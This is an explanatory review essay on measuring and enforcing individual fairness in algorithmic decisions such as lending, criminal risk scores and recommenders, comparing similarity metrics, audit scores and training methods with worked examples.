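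Asking people to judge similarity doesn't necessarily avoid the problem either, since they can share a bias. Wang and colleagues paid former jurors a bonus for accurate predictions, which also rewarded them for reproducing any bias in the records of reoffending. The computer scientist Rayid Ghani told Nature that his team had compared algorithms with human decision-makers in public health, criminal justice and education, and had found the algorithms biased but less so than the people. Those analyses were unpublished and concerned decisions rather than judgments of similarity, but they are a reason not to treat human judgment as the neutral standard.

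A feature metric is easier to correct. Its designer can give past arrests little or no weight and keep the features that seem sound. Outcome distance depends on a single label, so when that label is wrong, no other part of the metric can compensate.

### How far a better outcome helps

Defenders of outcome distance can reply that a bad label should be replaced with a better one. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from their own study that "label biases are fixable", and that fixing them requires different data rather than new statistical techniques. Coots and colleagues agree, "at least in some circumstances".

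Health care is a favourable setting for correcting a wrong label. Records of illness already existed alongside records of cost, so the developer could switch labels without collecting new data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased label. For diabetes, Coots and colleagues used a national survey that combined a blood test with a question about earlier diagnoses. A label based on the question alone would have underestimated risk in groups with less access to doctors, and the blood test largely removes that problem.

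Criminal justice is a much harder case, because usually only arrests and convictions are recorded. Corbett-Davies and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there was "no easy solution". The usual compromise is to predict arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe depend less on how police treat different groups. Suppose 6% of both groups commit a violent crime, and police catch 70% of the offenders in A and 75% of those in B. The recorded rates are 4.2% and 4.5%, so the false distance falls from 0.09 to 0.003. But this distance leaves out other crimes a court may care about, such as burglary.

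Choosing a different outcome to predict does not help with selective labels. If a person never got a loan, the lender has no late payments, default or profit to record for them.

When the true outcome is expensive but possible to observe, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample, which may be enough to test a model even if it is too small to train one. When the true outcome cannot be observed, they suggest simulating it under a range of plausible assumptions to see whether the choice of features still holds up.

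Obermeyer told Nature that rerunning an algorithm with another variable is easy, and "the hard part is: what is that other variable?" Avoidable cost and chronic illness were both reasonable labels for the hospital programme, but the top group would have been 21.0% Black using avoidable cost and 26.7% Black using chronic illness. To choose between them, a hospital has to decide whether the programme exists to prevent emergencies or to help the people with the most illnesses. That is a judgment about which patients count as similar, which is the kind of judgment outcome distance was supposed to make unnecessary.

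## How audits score individual fairness and why the scores disagree

Anyone who audits a finished system also has to decide who counts as similar. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2026) singles out three kinds of score. The first checks the Lipschitz condition and the second compares each person with their nearest neighbours, so both need a feature distance. The third, the generalised entropy index, compares decisions with labels instead, and it can rank two systems in the opposite order from the other two.

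### Counting the pairs that break the condition

The violation rate is the share of pairs whose gap in treatment is larger than the distance between them:

violation rate = P( D(M(x), M(y)) > d(x, y) ).

The rate counts a tiny breach and a huge one equally, so it helps to report the average excess too:

average excess = average of max(0, D(M(x), M(y)) − d(x, y)).

*Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (2026) uses both measures to compare a model's predictions on different tasks, with a fixed tolerance in place of d(x, y).

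Suppose applicants A and B are 0.1 apart, B and C are 0.3 apart, and A and C are 0.4 apart. A lender approves them with probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.45. The difference in approval probability exceeds the distance by 0.10 for A and B and by 0.05 for A and C, so the violation rate is two in three and the average excess across all three pairs is 0.05. If the lender doubles every distance, the violation rate falls to zero, although the approval probabilities haven't changed.

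A low violation rate can also hide a serious wrong. If a lender approves all but one of 1,000 applicants with almost identical records, the refused applicant appears in only 999 of the 499,500 pairs, so the violation rate is 0.2%. The largest ratio of treatment gap to distance would reveal the refusal, but a single noisy pair can determine that ratio. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues therefore use the 99th percentile of the ratios, which is more stable but ignores the 4,995 pairs with the largest ratios in this example, including every pair with the refused applicant.

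A single pair of people that breaks the condition proves a violation, but finding none proves little unless the auditor has checked the pairs of similar people. Most randomly chosen people are far apart, and the condition hardly restricts how a system treats them. Keeping a list of the pairs that break the condition is also useful. Ben-David and colleagues adapt scores of individual unfairness to show how the harm is spread across subgroups, while keeping the evidence about each person.

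### Comparing each person with their neighbours

The consistency score goes back to work by Zemel and colleagues in 2013. Let ŷ be a person's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. For n people and k neighbours each, the score is

consistency = 1 − (1/n) Σᵢ | ŷᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ ŷⱼ |,

where the inner sum covers the k people nearest to person i. The term between the bars is the share of a person's neighbours who got the opposite decision. A score of 1 means that everyone got the same decision as all their neighbours.

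The consistency score uses distance only to choose each person's neighbours. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) describes the original score as using Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences in each feature, while Pérez-Peralta and colleagues use straight-line distance. The units can also change the score. If a lender approves Priya and Quentin from the earlier example and refuses Rosa, consistency with one neighbour each is 0.67 with income in thousands of dollars and 0.33 with income in tens of thousands, because Priya's nearest neighbour changes from Quentin to Rosa.

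The average consistency score also hides individual cases. Zhao and Ng calculated consistency for an ordinary model on the Adult income data, using five neighbours, and got 0.893. Yet 8.6% of people in the test set, about 800, got a different prediction from most of their neighbours. With 15 neighbours, consistency fell to 0.866.

Zhao and Ng's score uses predicted probabilities, while the standard score uses yes/no predictions, and the two ranked people very differently. Their rank correlation was 0.26 on Adult and −0.04 on COMPAS, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. An auditor choosing whose cases to reopen would therefore pick largely different people depending on the score.

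A score based on averages may improve faster than the treatment of individual pairs, because gaps in opposite directions can cancel out. When Zhao and Ng trained a model on the Adult dataset with their strongest fairness penalty, the average gap between each person and the mean of their neighbours fell by 81%, but the average gap between pairs of neighbours fell by only 25%.

High consistency means that a system rarely makes different decisions about people whom the metric places close together. Those decisions can still be bad, since a system that refuses everyone also scores 1. On COMPAS, as Zhao and Ng strengthened their penalty, consistency rose from 0.880 to 0.987, while the chance that the model ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender fell from 67% to 62%.

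### Comparing decisions with labels

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed their measure from economics, where researchers use it to study unequal incomes. In place of income, they give each person a benefit:

b = decision − label + 1.

Here the label is 1 for someone who repays and 0 for someone who defaults. A borrower who gets a loan and defaults has a benefit of 2, an applicant wrongly refused has 0, and anyone who gets the right decision has 1. If μ is the average benefit, the generalised entropy index is

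GE(α) = 1/(nα(α − 1)) · Σᵢ [ (bᵢ/μ)^α − 1 ].

The generalized entropy index is 0 when everyone has the same benefit. The auditor chooses α, which sets how much weight the index gives to different parts of the distribution of benefits. At α = 2, according to the documentation of AIF360, an open-source auditing toolkit, the index is half the squared coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. At α = 0, the formula uses logarithms, and a single wrongful refusal makes the index infinite.

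Speicher and colleagues give an example with ten people, five of whom deserve approval. The table shows the index at α = 2 for their two classifiers and for a third, C₃, added here for comparison. The last column shows the index when the definition of benefit adds 2 instead of 1.

| Classifier | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Index, adding 1 | Index, adding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₁ | 2 | 2 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
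| C₂ | 3 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.075 |
| C₃ | 4 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.047 |

Changing the constant moves C₃ from worst to best. Speicher and colleagues accept that the right values depend on the context. *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness* (2022) uses the form a(decision − label) + c without fixing a or c.

The index splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. The ten people belong to three groups. Inequality between the groups accounts for 0.025 of C₁'s 0.200 and for none of C₂'s score, because all three groups have the same average benefit under C₂. An auditor who looked only at groups would prefer C₂, even though it makes more mistakes about individuals.

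With yes/no decisions, the index contains no more information than a count of errors. If p is the share of people wrongly approved and q is the share wrongly refused, then at α = 2

GE = ½ [ (1 + 3p − q)/(1 + p − q)² − 1 ].

The index doesn't depend on which people suffer the errors or how similar they are to people who got better results. It also tends to rate lenient decisions as fairer. If 90% of applicants would default, refusing everyone gives an index of 0.056, while approving everyone gives a lower index of 0.012 because most people then share the same undeserved benefit.

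A low index therefore shows that a system's errors, measured against the labels, create little inequality. Speicher and colleagues assume that each label is what the person deserves, so any bias in the labels also biases the index. An auditor also can't calculate the index for refused applicants without guessing whether they would have repaid.

### Two applicants and two rankings

Vera and Will have nearly identical features, but Vera would repay a loan and Will would default. Each is the other's only neighbour. A high consistency score is good, and so is a low entropy index.

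| Decision | Consistency | Entropy index (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Approve both | 1 | 0.056 |
| Approve only Vera | 0 | 0 |
| Approve only Will | 0 | 0.5 |
| Refuse both | 1 | 0.5 |

Approving both applicants gives them benefits of 1 and 2, which average 1.5, so the entropy index is ¼ × [(1/1.5)² + (2/1.5)² − 2] = 0.056. Approving only Vera gives both applicants a benefit of 1, so the index is 0. Approving only Vera is therefore fairer by the entropy index, even though it gets the worst possible consistency score and approving both gets a perfect one.

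Which score to trust depends on how the lender told Vera and Will apart. Suppose many applicants have nearly identical features and each has a 50% chance of repaying. Approving everyone gives an index of 0.056, while approving a random half gives 0.25, so both scores favour equal treatment. If the lender can predict who will repay, it can get the index below 0.056 by approving only some of them. When the two scores conflict across many similar people, the system is probably using information that the feature distance leaves out.

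That information might be a recent job loss, which most people would consider relevant, or a postcode, which many would not. The conflict gives an auditor a reason to find out what the system relied on. With a single pair like Vera and Will, the conflict may be due to chance.

### Changing the distance in hiring and fraud detection

*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the choice of feature distance affects an audit. It used two simulations of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. In one, the program built a team of 100 employees from applicants modelled on the Belgian population. In the other, it decided which credit card transactions to check for fraud, and about 10% of the transactions were fraudulent.

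They trained the program to perform well and satisfy statistical parity, then scored its individual fairness under three distances that all ignored sensitive features. In hiring, the scores were similar across distances, except that one measure gave a different result under Bray-Curtis distance, which divides the total difference between two people's features by the total of those features. In fraud detection, the choice of distance mattered more, and the same measure gave a very different result under Bray-Curtis than under the other two.

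This is weaker evidence about distances than it appears. The measure in question is

−1 + average over all pairs of [ d(i, j) − D(Mᵢ, Mⱼ) ].

Changing the metric d changes the average distance but not the average gap in treatment. The scores of any two policies judged on the same people therefore shift by the same amount, and their ranking stays the same. The published formulas also use opposite scales: for identical people, Bray-Curtis distance is 0 and the other two measures are 1. This mismatch may partly explain the difference in fraud detection. Because the score uses averages, a large distance in one pair can offset a violation in another, which the Lipschitz condition does not allow.

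In both simulations, programs trained to do well on the all-pairs score did poorly on consistency, and vice versa. In fraud detection, a program that ignores most transactions treats most pairs alike, and Cimpean and colleagues warn that this can make its all-pairs score misleadingly good.

### Similar users and useful recommendations

In recommender systems, treating two people with similar tastes alike could mean recommending them similar films, or different films that they enjoy equally. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity*, compared fairness measures on four datasets of music, video and film choices, using seven recommenders. Most existing measures compared how well the recommendations worked for different users, regardless of whether the users were similar. The one exception, UF, compared the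 items that similar users received but didn't account for whether those users liked them.

One proposed measure, PUF, multiplies the gap in effectiveness between two users by their similarity and averages the result over pairs. Lower values mean fairer recommendations. To test the measures, researchers started with relevant recommendations for everyone and replaced them with irrelevant ones for 10% more users at a time. Unfairness should peak when half the users get relevant recommendations and half get irrelevant ones. Only PUF and the standard deviation of effectiveness followed that pattern, while UF hardly moved. When the researchers changed how similar the users were, PUF and UF changed but the standard deviation stayed the same.

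The study makes a good case that existing measures miss half of the definition, but PUF has problems too. On the sparsest dataset, where users had little in common, PUF was at most 0.0003 for every recommender, so a score near 0 may mean only that there were few similar users to compare. PUF scores also tend to be better for weak recommenders. On one set of film ratings, the least accurate of the seven recommenders had the best PUF score. Of its top-ten recommendations, 10.7% were relevant, compared with 15.4% for the most accurate recommender.

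### When anonymous records look alike

A fairness score can improve because the data have lost detail. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) trained models on anonymised versions of three datasets, repeating each experiment 40 times. One of their anonymisation methods, k-anonymity, replaces exact values with broad categories and deletes some records until every remaining record matches at least k − 1 others.

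On Adult, the average gap in predictions between similar people fell almost to 0 once k reached 10. At k = 100, however, the gap between men and women in the share of high earners the model correctly identified had grown from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. (This is a fourfold increase, not the "four orders of magnitude" given in the abstract.) The measures of individual fairness also disagreed, since the largest ratio of prediction gap to distance tended to get worse for k between 2 and 50.

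Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to records becoming more alike, and warn against reading it as fairer treatment. They coarsened the test data in the same way as the training data, so the audit could not measure differences that anonymisation had removed. If anonymisation sorts incomes into $10,000 bands, applicants earning $49,900 and $50,100 fall into different bands and may get different decisions. They are almost identical in the original data but a whole band apart in the anonymised data, so the breach of individual fairness looks smaller or disappears. An auditor with lawful access to the original records should measure distances in those records.

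### Comparing the answers of language models

Audits of language models often have to compare texts instead of decisions. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that checks whether a model answers otherwise identical people differently because of a sensitive attribute. The distance between the people is 0 by design, so the difficult choice is how to measure D, the distance between the answers.

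CAFFE records a "fairness bug" when the similarity between two answers falls below a chosen threshold. Its developers considered three ways to measure similarity and chose between them mainly on results at a threshold of 0.9. One of the three uses BERT, an older language model, to turn each answer into an embedding, then compares the directions of the two embeddings.

The threshold is hard to justify in general. Two long letters that differ only in whether they approve a loan could have very similar embeddings, while two equally helpful answers in different words might not. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) notes that there is little consensus on how to set the tolerance even when auditors compare groups. An embedding audit can find answers that change with a stated attribute, but a person should read the flagged answers before calling them unfair. The audit does not test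 whether the model treats people with slightly different records consistently.

### What an audit report must disclose

For a score based on feature distance to mean anything, the report should state:

- which features the distance includes, with their units and weights, who chose them, and whether any could stand in for a protected attribute;
- the constant that converts distance into a permitted gap in treatment, if the score uses one;
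- whether the audit compares probabilities or final decisions;
- how the auditor selected pairs or neighbours, and how many people had nobody close enough for a fair comparison;
- which population supplied the comparisons, since Zhao and Ng point out that a person's score can change when other people join or leave the data;
- how the worst-treated individuals and each protected group fared, as well as the average.

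For the entropy index, the report should state the label, the value of α, the constants in the benefit formula, and how the auditor handled people with unobserved outcomes.

The audit report should also print the formula and state whether high or low scores are better, because published versions contain mistakes. An older page of the AIF360 documentation misplaces the division by k in the consistency score. With five neighbours, that formula would give 0.2 if a lender approved everyone and 1 if it refused everyone. AIF360 now prints the correct formula, but Cimpean and colleagues' paper has the same error, which makes its consistency results harder to interpret.

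Pérez-Peralta and colleagues reverse a sign in the entropy index, which would make the index negative whenever benefits are unequal. Fidelity's *About Algorithmic Fairness* has the correct sign. Arcolezi and colleagues define one of their measures as the share of neighbours with the same prediction, yet treat lower values as fairer. These may be printing errors that don't affect the code, but a reader can't tell from the score alone.

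## Combining outcomes with human judgment and group comparisons

A lender without a full feature metric can combine a limited number of human judgments with the records it already holds, rather than measure similarity by outcomes alone. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, ask judges only which people are equally deserving, not how far apart they are.

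### Linking people at the same rank

The judgments form a fairness graph, which links pairs of people who deserve similar treatment. When people are easy to compare, a judge can link them directly or sort them into classes. When they come from groups that are hard to compare, judges rank people within each group, and the method links those at the same rank across groups. For instance, researchers in machine learning tend to have more citations than those in programming languages because the fields publish differently, so a recruiter might match the top tenth of one field with the top tenth of the other.

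Suppose a lender ranks five applicants in each of two groups by their estimated risk of default.

| Rank within group | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Safest | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Riskiest | 0.40 | 0.60 |

B's safest applicant has an outcome distance of 0 from A's third-safest and 0.10 from A's safest. The fairness graph instead links the safest applicants in A and B.

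Using such links assumes that the groups do not differ in what the decision should reward, and that the gap in risk comes from bad measurement or from circumstances the lender should disregard. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that the graph treats people at the same rank as alike "irrespective of their true risk". This is the "we're all equal" assumption of Friedler and colleagues, applied at each rank. It works well in the earlier arrest example, where the groups offend equally often but police catch more of one group's offenders. Uneven policing scales every risk within a group by the same factor, so the ranking within each group stays the same. If the true risks also have the same distribution in both groups, the links join people whose true risks are equal. If one group does offend more, the links join people with different true risks.

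The method then gives each person a new representation z, a short list of weighted sums of their features. It chooses the weights that minimise

(1 − w) Σ Nᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + w Σ Fᵢⱼ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖².

Nᵢⱼ is positive for near neighbours in feature space and increases as they get closer. Fᵢⱼ is 1 for linked people and 0 for everyone else. The first sum preserves the information in the features, the second places linked people close together, and w sets the balance between them. A further constraint stops the method from mapping everybody to the same point. An eigenvector calculation gives the exact solution, and any ordinary model can then be trained to predict the outcome from z. The graph is used only during training, so predictions for new applicants require only their features.

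For example, applicants might have an academic score and a supplementary score that coaching can inflate, with z a single number. One linked pair differs only in the supplementary score, by 1, and one pair of neighbours differs only in the academic score, by 0.5. With both pair weights set to 1, a representation that keeps only the academic score has a loss of 0.25(1 − w), and one that keeps only the supplementary score has a loss of w. The best choice is the academic score when w is above 0.2, but below 0.2 it is the supplementary score, as it would be without the judgments.

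Lahoti and colleagues tested the method on simulated university admissions in which one group had inflated supplementary scores. The links between applicants improved accuracy as well as fairness, because they corrected for the inflation. Using 600 of the 360,000 possible pairs worked almost as well as using them all. However, the judgments came from two logistic regressions, one for each group, rather than from people.

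A test on the Communities and Crime dataset used residents' actual star ratings of about 1,500 neighbourhoods as the human judgments. Consistency between linked neighbourhoods reached 68% with all the ratings and 59% with a tenth of them. Error rates became nearly equal between majority-white communities and the rest, but the predictions became less accurate and less consistent between communities with similar features. The ratings may themselves be biased, since residents tend to think well of their neighbourhood's safety.

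For COMPAS, Lahoti and colleagues thought it virtually impossible for a judge to compare defendants across races fairly, so they linked defendants from different racial groups who had the same rank within their own group. They took the ranks from COMPAS's own scores, not from human judgments. The method matched its rivals on accuracy and individual fairness and beat them on equality between groups. Much of that equality comes from the links themselves, because 55% of the African-American defendants and 41% of the others had a recorded rearrest, and linking by rank trains the model to disregard this difference. The paper's general conclusion that the method was consistently best on individual fairness by a substantial margin doesn't fit this dataset.

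Rank links can correct label bias that affects a whole group evenly, which multiplying outcome distance by a constant cannot do. But the method gives no guarantee for any pair, and any errors in the ranking within a group carry over to the links.

### Averages over many sets of pairs

The panel in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* gives numerical distances for only a random sample of pairs, and its answers may be noisy as long as they are right on average. The designer also chooses a large collection of overlapping sets of pairs, such as every set that a short decision tree can describe. A model f satisfies metric multifairness if, for every set S in the collection,

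average over S of |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ average over S of d(x, x′) + τ,

where τ is a small tolerance.

The protection depends on how fine the sets of pairs are. Suppose 80% of group P and 40% of group Q have good payment records, and the metric puts two people at distance 1 if one has a good record and the other a poor one, and at distance 0 otherwise. The average distance between a member of P and a member of Q is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. If the only set consists of all such pairs, a lender may approve everyone in P with probability 0.78 and everyone in Q with probability 0.22. Applicants from Q with good records then do far worse than applicants from P with poor ones. Adding the set of cross-group pairs in which both people have good records exposes the problem, because the average distance in that set is 0 while the gap in treatment is still 0.56.

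At each training step, the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the breach if some set breaks the condition, and otherwise to reduce prediction error. A lender can also apply the procedure to a finished model's scores without the model's training data, but the guarantee then covers only the people whose scores the procedure adjusted.

Leaving out constants and smaller factors, the number of distances the panel must supply is

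log(number of sets / probability of failure) / (q τ²),

where q is the smallest share of the sampled pairs that any set contains. Each set needs enough sampled pairs to estimate its average distance. With q = 0.01, τ = 0.05 and a 5% probability of failure, the formula gives about 400,000 answers for a thousand sets and 670,000 for a million. Extra sets are cheap, while smaller sets and tighter tolerances are expensive. These numbers are small only beside the 500 billion pairs in a population of a million.

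The panel's metric can be anything, so it can restore distinctions that outcome distance loses. Kim and colleagues suggest combining credit scores with a second metric that treats the top percentiles of each subpopulation alike. If distance is the average of the risk gap and the rank gap in the table above, B's safest applicant is 0.05 from A's safest and 0.20 from A's third-safest, who is two places lower out of five (a rank gap of 0.40). The lender can change the amount of correction by weighting the two gaps differently.

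Individuals still have no guarantee about their own case. Suppose the average distance between pairs in a set is 0.02 and τ is 0.03, so the average gap in treatment is at most 0.05. For at least three-quarters of the pairs, the gap then exceeds the distance by no more than 0.20, but for nine-tenths of them the guaranteed limit rises to 0.50. An applicant can't prove a breach by pointing to one similar person who got a better decision, and someone who belongs to no sufficiently large set has no protection.

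Searching a million sets at every step is also slow, and under standard cryptographic assumptions no efficient algorithm can find near-optimal predictions for every possible collection of sets. Kim and colleagues reported no experiments.

### A complete metric with a few failures

Approximate metric-fairness, from Rothblum and Yona, instead requires the lender to have the whole metric, but lets the lender exceed the permitted gap by more than a slack γ for a share α of pairs. This protects every group much larger than α, whereas metric multifairness protects only the sets in its collection.

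Even a small α can allow unfair treatment of particular people. Among 1,000 applicants, α = 1% permits 4,995 failing pairs. For any five applicants, 4,985 pairs include at least one of them. A lender could therefore treat those five unfairly compared with every other applicant and stay within the limit.

Counting failures makes training difficult, because a pair changes from acceptable to unacceptable at a single point. Rothblum and Yona instead require the average amount by which gaps exceed distances to be at most αγ. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, the limit is 0.005. If more than 5% of pairs exceeded their distance by more than 0.1, those pairs alone would push the average above it. The resulting algorithms are efficient for linear models and for logistic models whose curve is not too steep. For logistic models, the running time grows exponentially with the steepness, so training becomes slow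 as the curve approaches a hard cut-off.

Rothblum and Yona allow some failures of fairness because they prove that perfect fairness can be computationally intractable. Their proof uses two metrics. The first puts every two people at distance 1, while the second puts each person at distance 0 from a hidden counterpart with the opposite label. No efficient algorithm can tell the metrics apart, so one that must always treat matched people alike can predict little better than chance under either metric. Rothblum and Yona concede that these metrics are contrived. A real metric might be easier to work with, but their method leaves the lender to find it.

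### Ignoring protected directions

Q, the applicant from Riverside, had finances that matched P's but a postcode that lowered the predicted chance of repayment. Comparing the two fairly requires a metric that ignores postcode where it stands in for race. Yurochkin and Sun (2021), in *SenSeI*, train models with metrics of this kind, which, as in FACE, ignore chosen "sensitive directions" in feature space. One way to find a direction is to train a linear model to predict the protected attribute and use its weights, which *Black Loans Matter* (2020) recommends for lending.

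Removing a direction from the metric can also remove legitimate information. Suppose a model predicts race from income and a postcode index with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the metric leaves out differences along the direction given by those weights. Two applicants who differ by 3 units of income and 4 of the index then have a distance of 0, so their income difference is lost along with their postcode difference. Two who differ by 4 units of income and −3 of the index keep their full distance of 5, because none of their difference lies along the removed direction.

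SenSeI then adds a penalty to the prediction error. For each person, the algorithm searches during training for a counterpart who is close under the metric but gets a very different prediction. The penalty R is the largest possible average gap in predictions between people and their counterparts when the average distance between them is at most ε. If R is at most δ, the share of people who have someone within ε of them with a prediction at least t away is at most δ/t. With δ = 0.01, for example, at most 10% of people can have someone that close whose prediction differs by 0.1 or more. Yurochkin and Sun also prove that R measured on a large sample is close to its value in the population, so a lender can check a finished model.

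They tested the method on three tasks. In the table, consistency is the share of comments or biographies whose prediction stays the same when identity terms or gendered pronouns are swapped. For Adult, it is the share of records whose prediction stays the same when marital status is changed.

| Task | Balanced accuracy, ordinary model | Balanced accuracy, SenSeI | Consistency, ordinary model | Consistency, SenSeI |
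|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic comments | 80.7% | 79.1% | 62.1% | 77.3% |
| Predicting occupation from a biography | 84.2% | 84.3% | 94.2% | 97.7% |
| Predicting income (Adult) | 82.9% | 76.8% | 84.8% | 94.5% |

Fairness did not reduce accuracy on the biographies, where pronouns were a misleading clue to occupation, but it reduced accuracy on Adult by six percentage points. The improved model for toxic comments still classified almost a quarter of them differently when only the identity term changed.

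A common objection is that invariance rules out corrective treatment. If a white and a Black applicant both score 1250 on an admissions test and differ in nothing else, a model that ignores race must treat them alike, even if the test understates the Black applicant's ability. The corrective predictor in *Equal Opportunity and Affirmative Action via Counterfactual Predictions* (2019) adjusts an applicant's test score for historical disadvantages associated with sex, so its decisions have to depend on sex, which conflicts with invariance. *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues more broadly that reparative action necessarily departs from strict mathematical equality.

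The objection is right about the metrics in Yurochkin and Sun's experiments, but it does not defeat the training method, which accepts other metrics. Take Fleisher's second university, which adds points to Black applicants' test scores. Suppose it adds 150, so that a white applicant with 1400 and a Black applicant with 1250 count as similar. Let g be 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones. The two applicants differ by +1 in g and −150 in score. If the metric ignores that combined direction instead of race alone, the only quantity it still compares is

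score + 150g,

which is the university's corrected score. Someone has to supply the 150, and the model has to know each applicant's race.

American law may forbid this. According to *On the Legal Compatibility of Fairness Definitions* (2019), the Supreme Court had barred racial quotas and point systems in admissions but allowed race as one of many factors in judging an individual. A fixed bonus of 150 is a point system. In 2023 the Court went further and ruled against the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina.

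### Spreading a few known similarities

Comparisons within a group are often easier than comparisons across groups. In *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2023), Tsepenekas, Brugere and colleagues assume that the distances within each group are known and ask experts only about pairs from different groups.

To compare two new applicants, the algorithm matches each to the nearest person in a sample of that applicant's own group, then uses the experts' distance between the two matches. If the matches are 0.30 apart and the applicants are 0.02 and 0.03 from their matches, the true distance must lie between 0.25 and 0.35, because the method assumes a form of the triangle inequality. A second version reduces the number of questions by grouping the sample into clusters and asking about one representative of each.

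On credit card data, with married people as one group and everyone else as the other, the estimates were off by 1.6% on average, compared with 3.1% to 3.7% for three standard regression methods. Clustering cut the number of questions by 80% to 85% across three datasets, with almost no loss of accuracy on the credit card data. But the answers came from a formula with random weights, not a human expert. At the experiment's settings, the method samples about 13,800 people from each group, which requires about 190 million questions without clustering and 36 million with it, more than any panel of people could answer in either case.

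The guarantee also weakens for people who have few others like them in their own group, whom Tsepenekas and colleagues call rare. Their stand-ins may be very different from them. The researchers prove that no algorithm with a finite sample can avoid this in general, so an applicant with an unusual history may again get the least reliable comparison.

*FairExpand* (Salganik, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2025) spreads known similarities through a network, such as users connected by purchases or papers connected by citations. It repeats two phases, 15 times in the main experiments. In the first, a neural network learns to classify the members of the network, with a penalty for giving known similar pairs different representations. In the second, another model uses those representations to predict which other pairs are similar, and the method adds the predicted pairs to the list of similar pairs.

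A missing similarity may mean that two people are different or only that nobody compared them, so the second model treats missing pairs as unknown. On its own, this model mostly suggests pairs among people who already have a known similarity. The method also adds some random pairs to reach the rest of the network.

The table compares an ordinary network, the first phase alone (an existing method, InFoRM) and FairExpand. Each cell gives the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy where 1 is perfect, followed by the bias. The bias is the sum of squared differences between the representations of test pairs, with each pair weighted by its similarity.

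| Data | Ordinary network | First phase alone | FairExpand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coauthor | 0.92 / 32,624 | 0.88 / 8,021 | 0.78 / 2,780 |
| Amazon | 0.93 / 62,277 | 0.85 / 8,982 | 0.81 / 5,712 |
| Flickr | 0.51 / 10,506 | 0.38 / 906 | 0.42 / 41 |
| Pubmed | 0.87 / 2,094 | 0.86 / 1,526 | 0.86 / 1,425 |
| Cora | 0.86 / 360 | 0.85 / 239 | 0.85 / 261 |
| Citeseer | 0.76 / 111 | 0.75 / 126 | 0.76 / 77 |

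Salganik and colleagues combine the accuracy a method keeps and the bias it removes into a balance score, weighted 70% and 30%. They report that FairExpand has the best balance on five of the six networks. However, applying their formula to the averages in the table gives 0.90 for the first phase alone and 0.87 for FairExpand on Coauthor, where the paper reports 0.81 and 0.84. By the same calculation, the first phase alone also scores higher on Amazon and Cora. Averaging over separate runs could explain small differences, but not one this large.

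As with the label-based penalties, shrinking every number in the representations lowers the bias measure without bringing people closer together in relative terms. Pairwise fair representations, which Salganik and colleagues also tested, had a bias of 0.00 on Citeseer but an F1 score of only 0.24.

The similarities in these experiments came from comparing features, not from experts. The network received the same features, which probably made the missing similarities easier to predict than human judgments would be. If the network wrongly predicts that two people are similar, the next round trains it to treat them alike.

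### Choosing between the methods

A lender that trusts its ranking within each group, and has reason to think the groups are equally deserving, can use pairwise fair representations at little expense. A lender that has a similarity metric but worries about whether fairness will hold for new applicants would do better with approximate metric-fairness. If the main concern is a proxy such as postcode, SenSeI addresses it most directly.

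| Method | Information needed | Guarantee | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise fair representations | Links between some equally deserving people, or rankings within groups | None for any pair | Rank links assume the groups are equally deserving |
| Metric multifairness | Distances for a random sample of pairs, and a collection of sets | Average gap within average distance plus τ, for every set | Individuals and small sets; no experiments |
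| Approximate metric-fairness | The whole metric | All but a share α of pairs within distance plus γ | A few people may bear all the failures |
| SenSeI | A metric that ignores chosen directions | A limit on the share of people whom the model treats very differently from someone similar | May discard relevant information; correction needs a different metric |
| Learning across groups | Distances within groups, and expert answers on cross pairs | Probably accurate distances for people who are not rare | Rare people; millions of questions at the tested settings |
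| FairExpand | A network and some known similarities | None | Wrong guesses spread; no test with human judgments |
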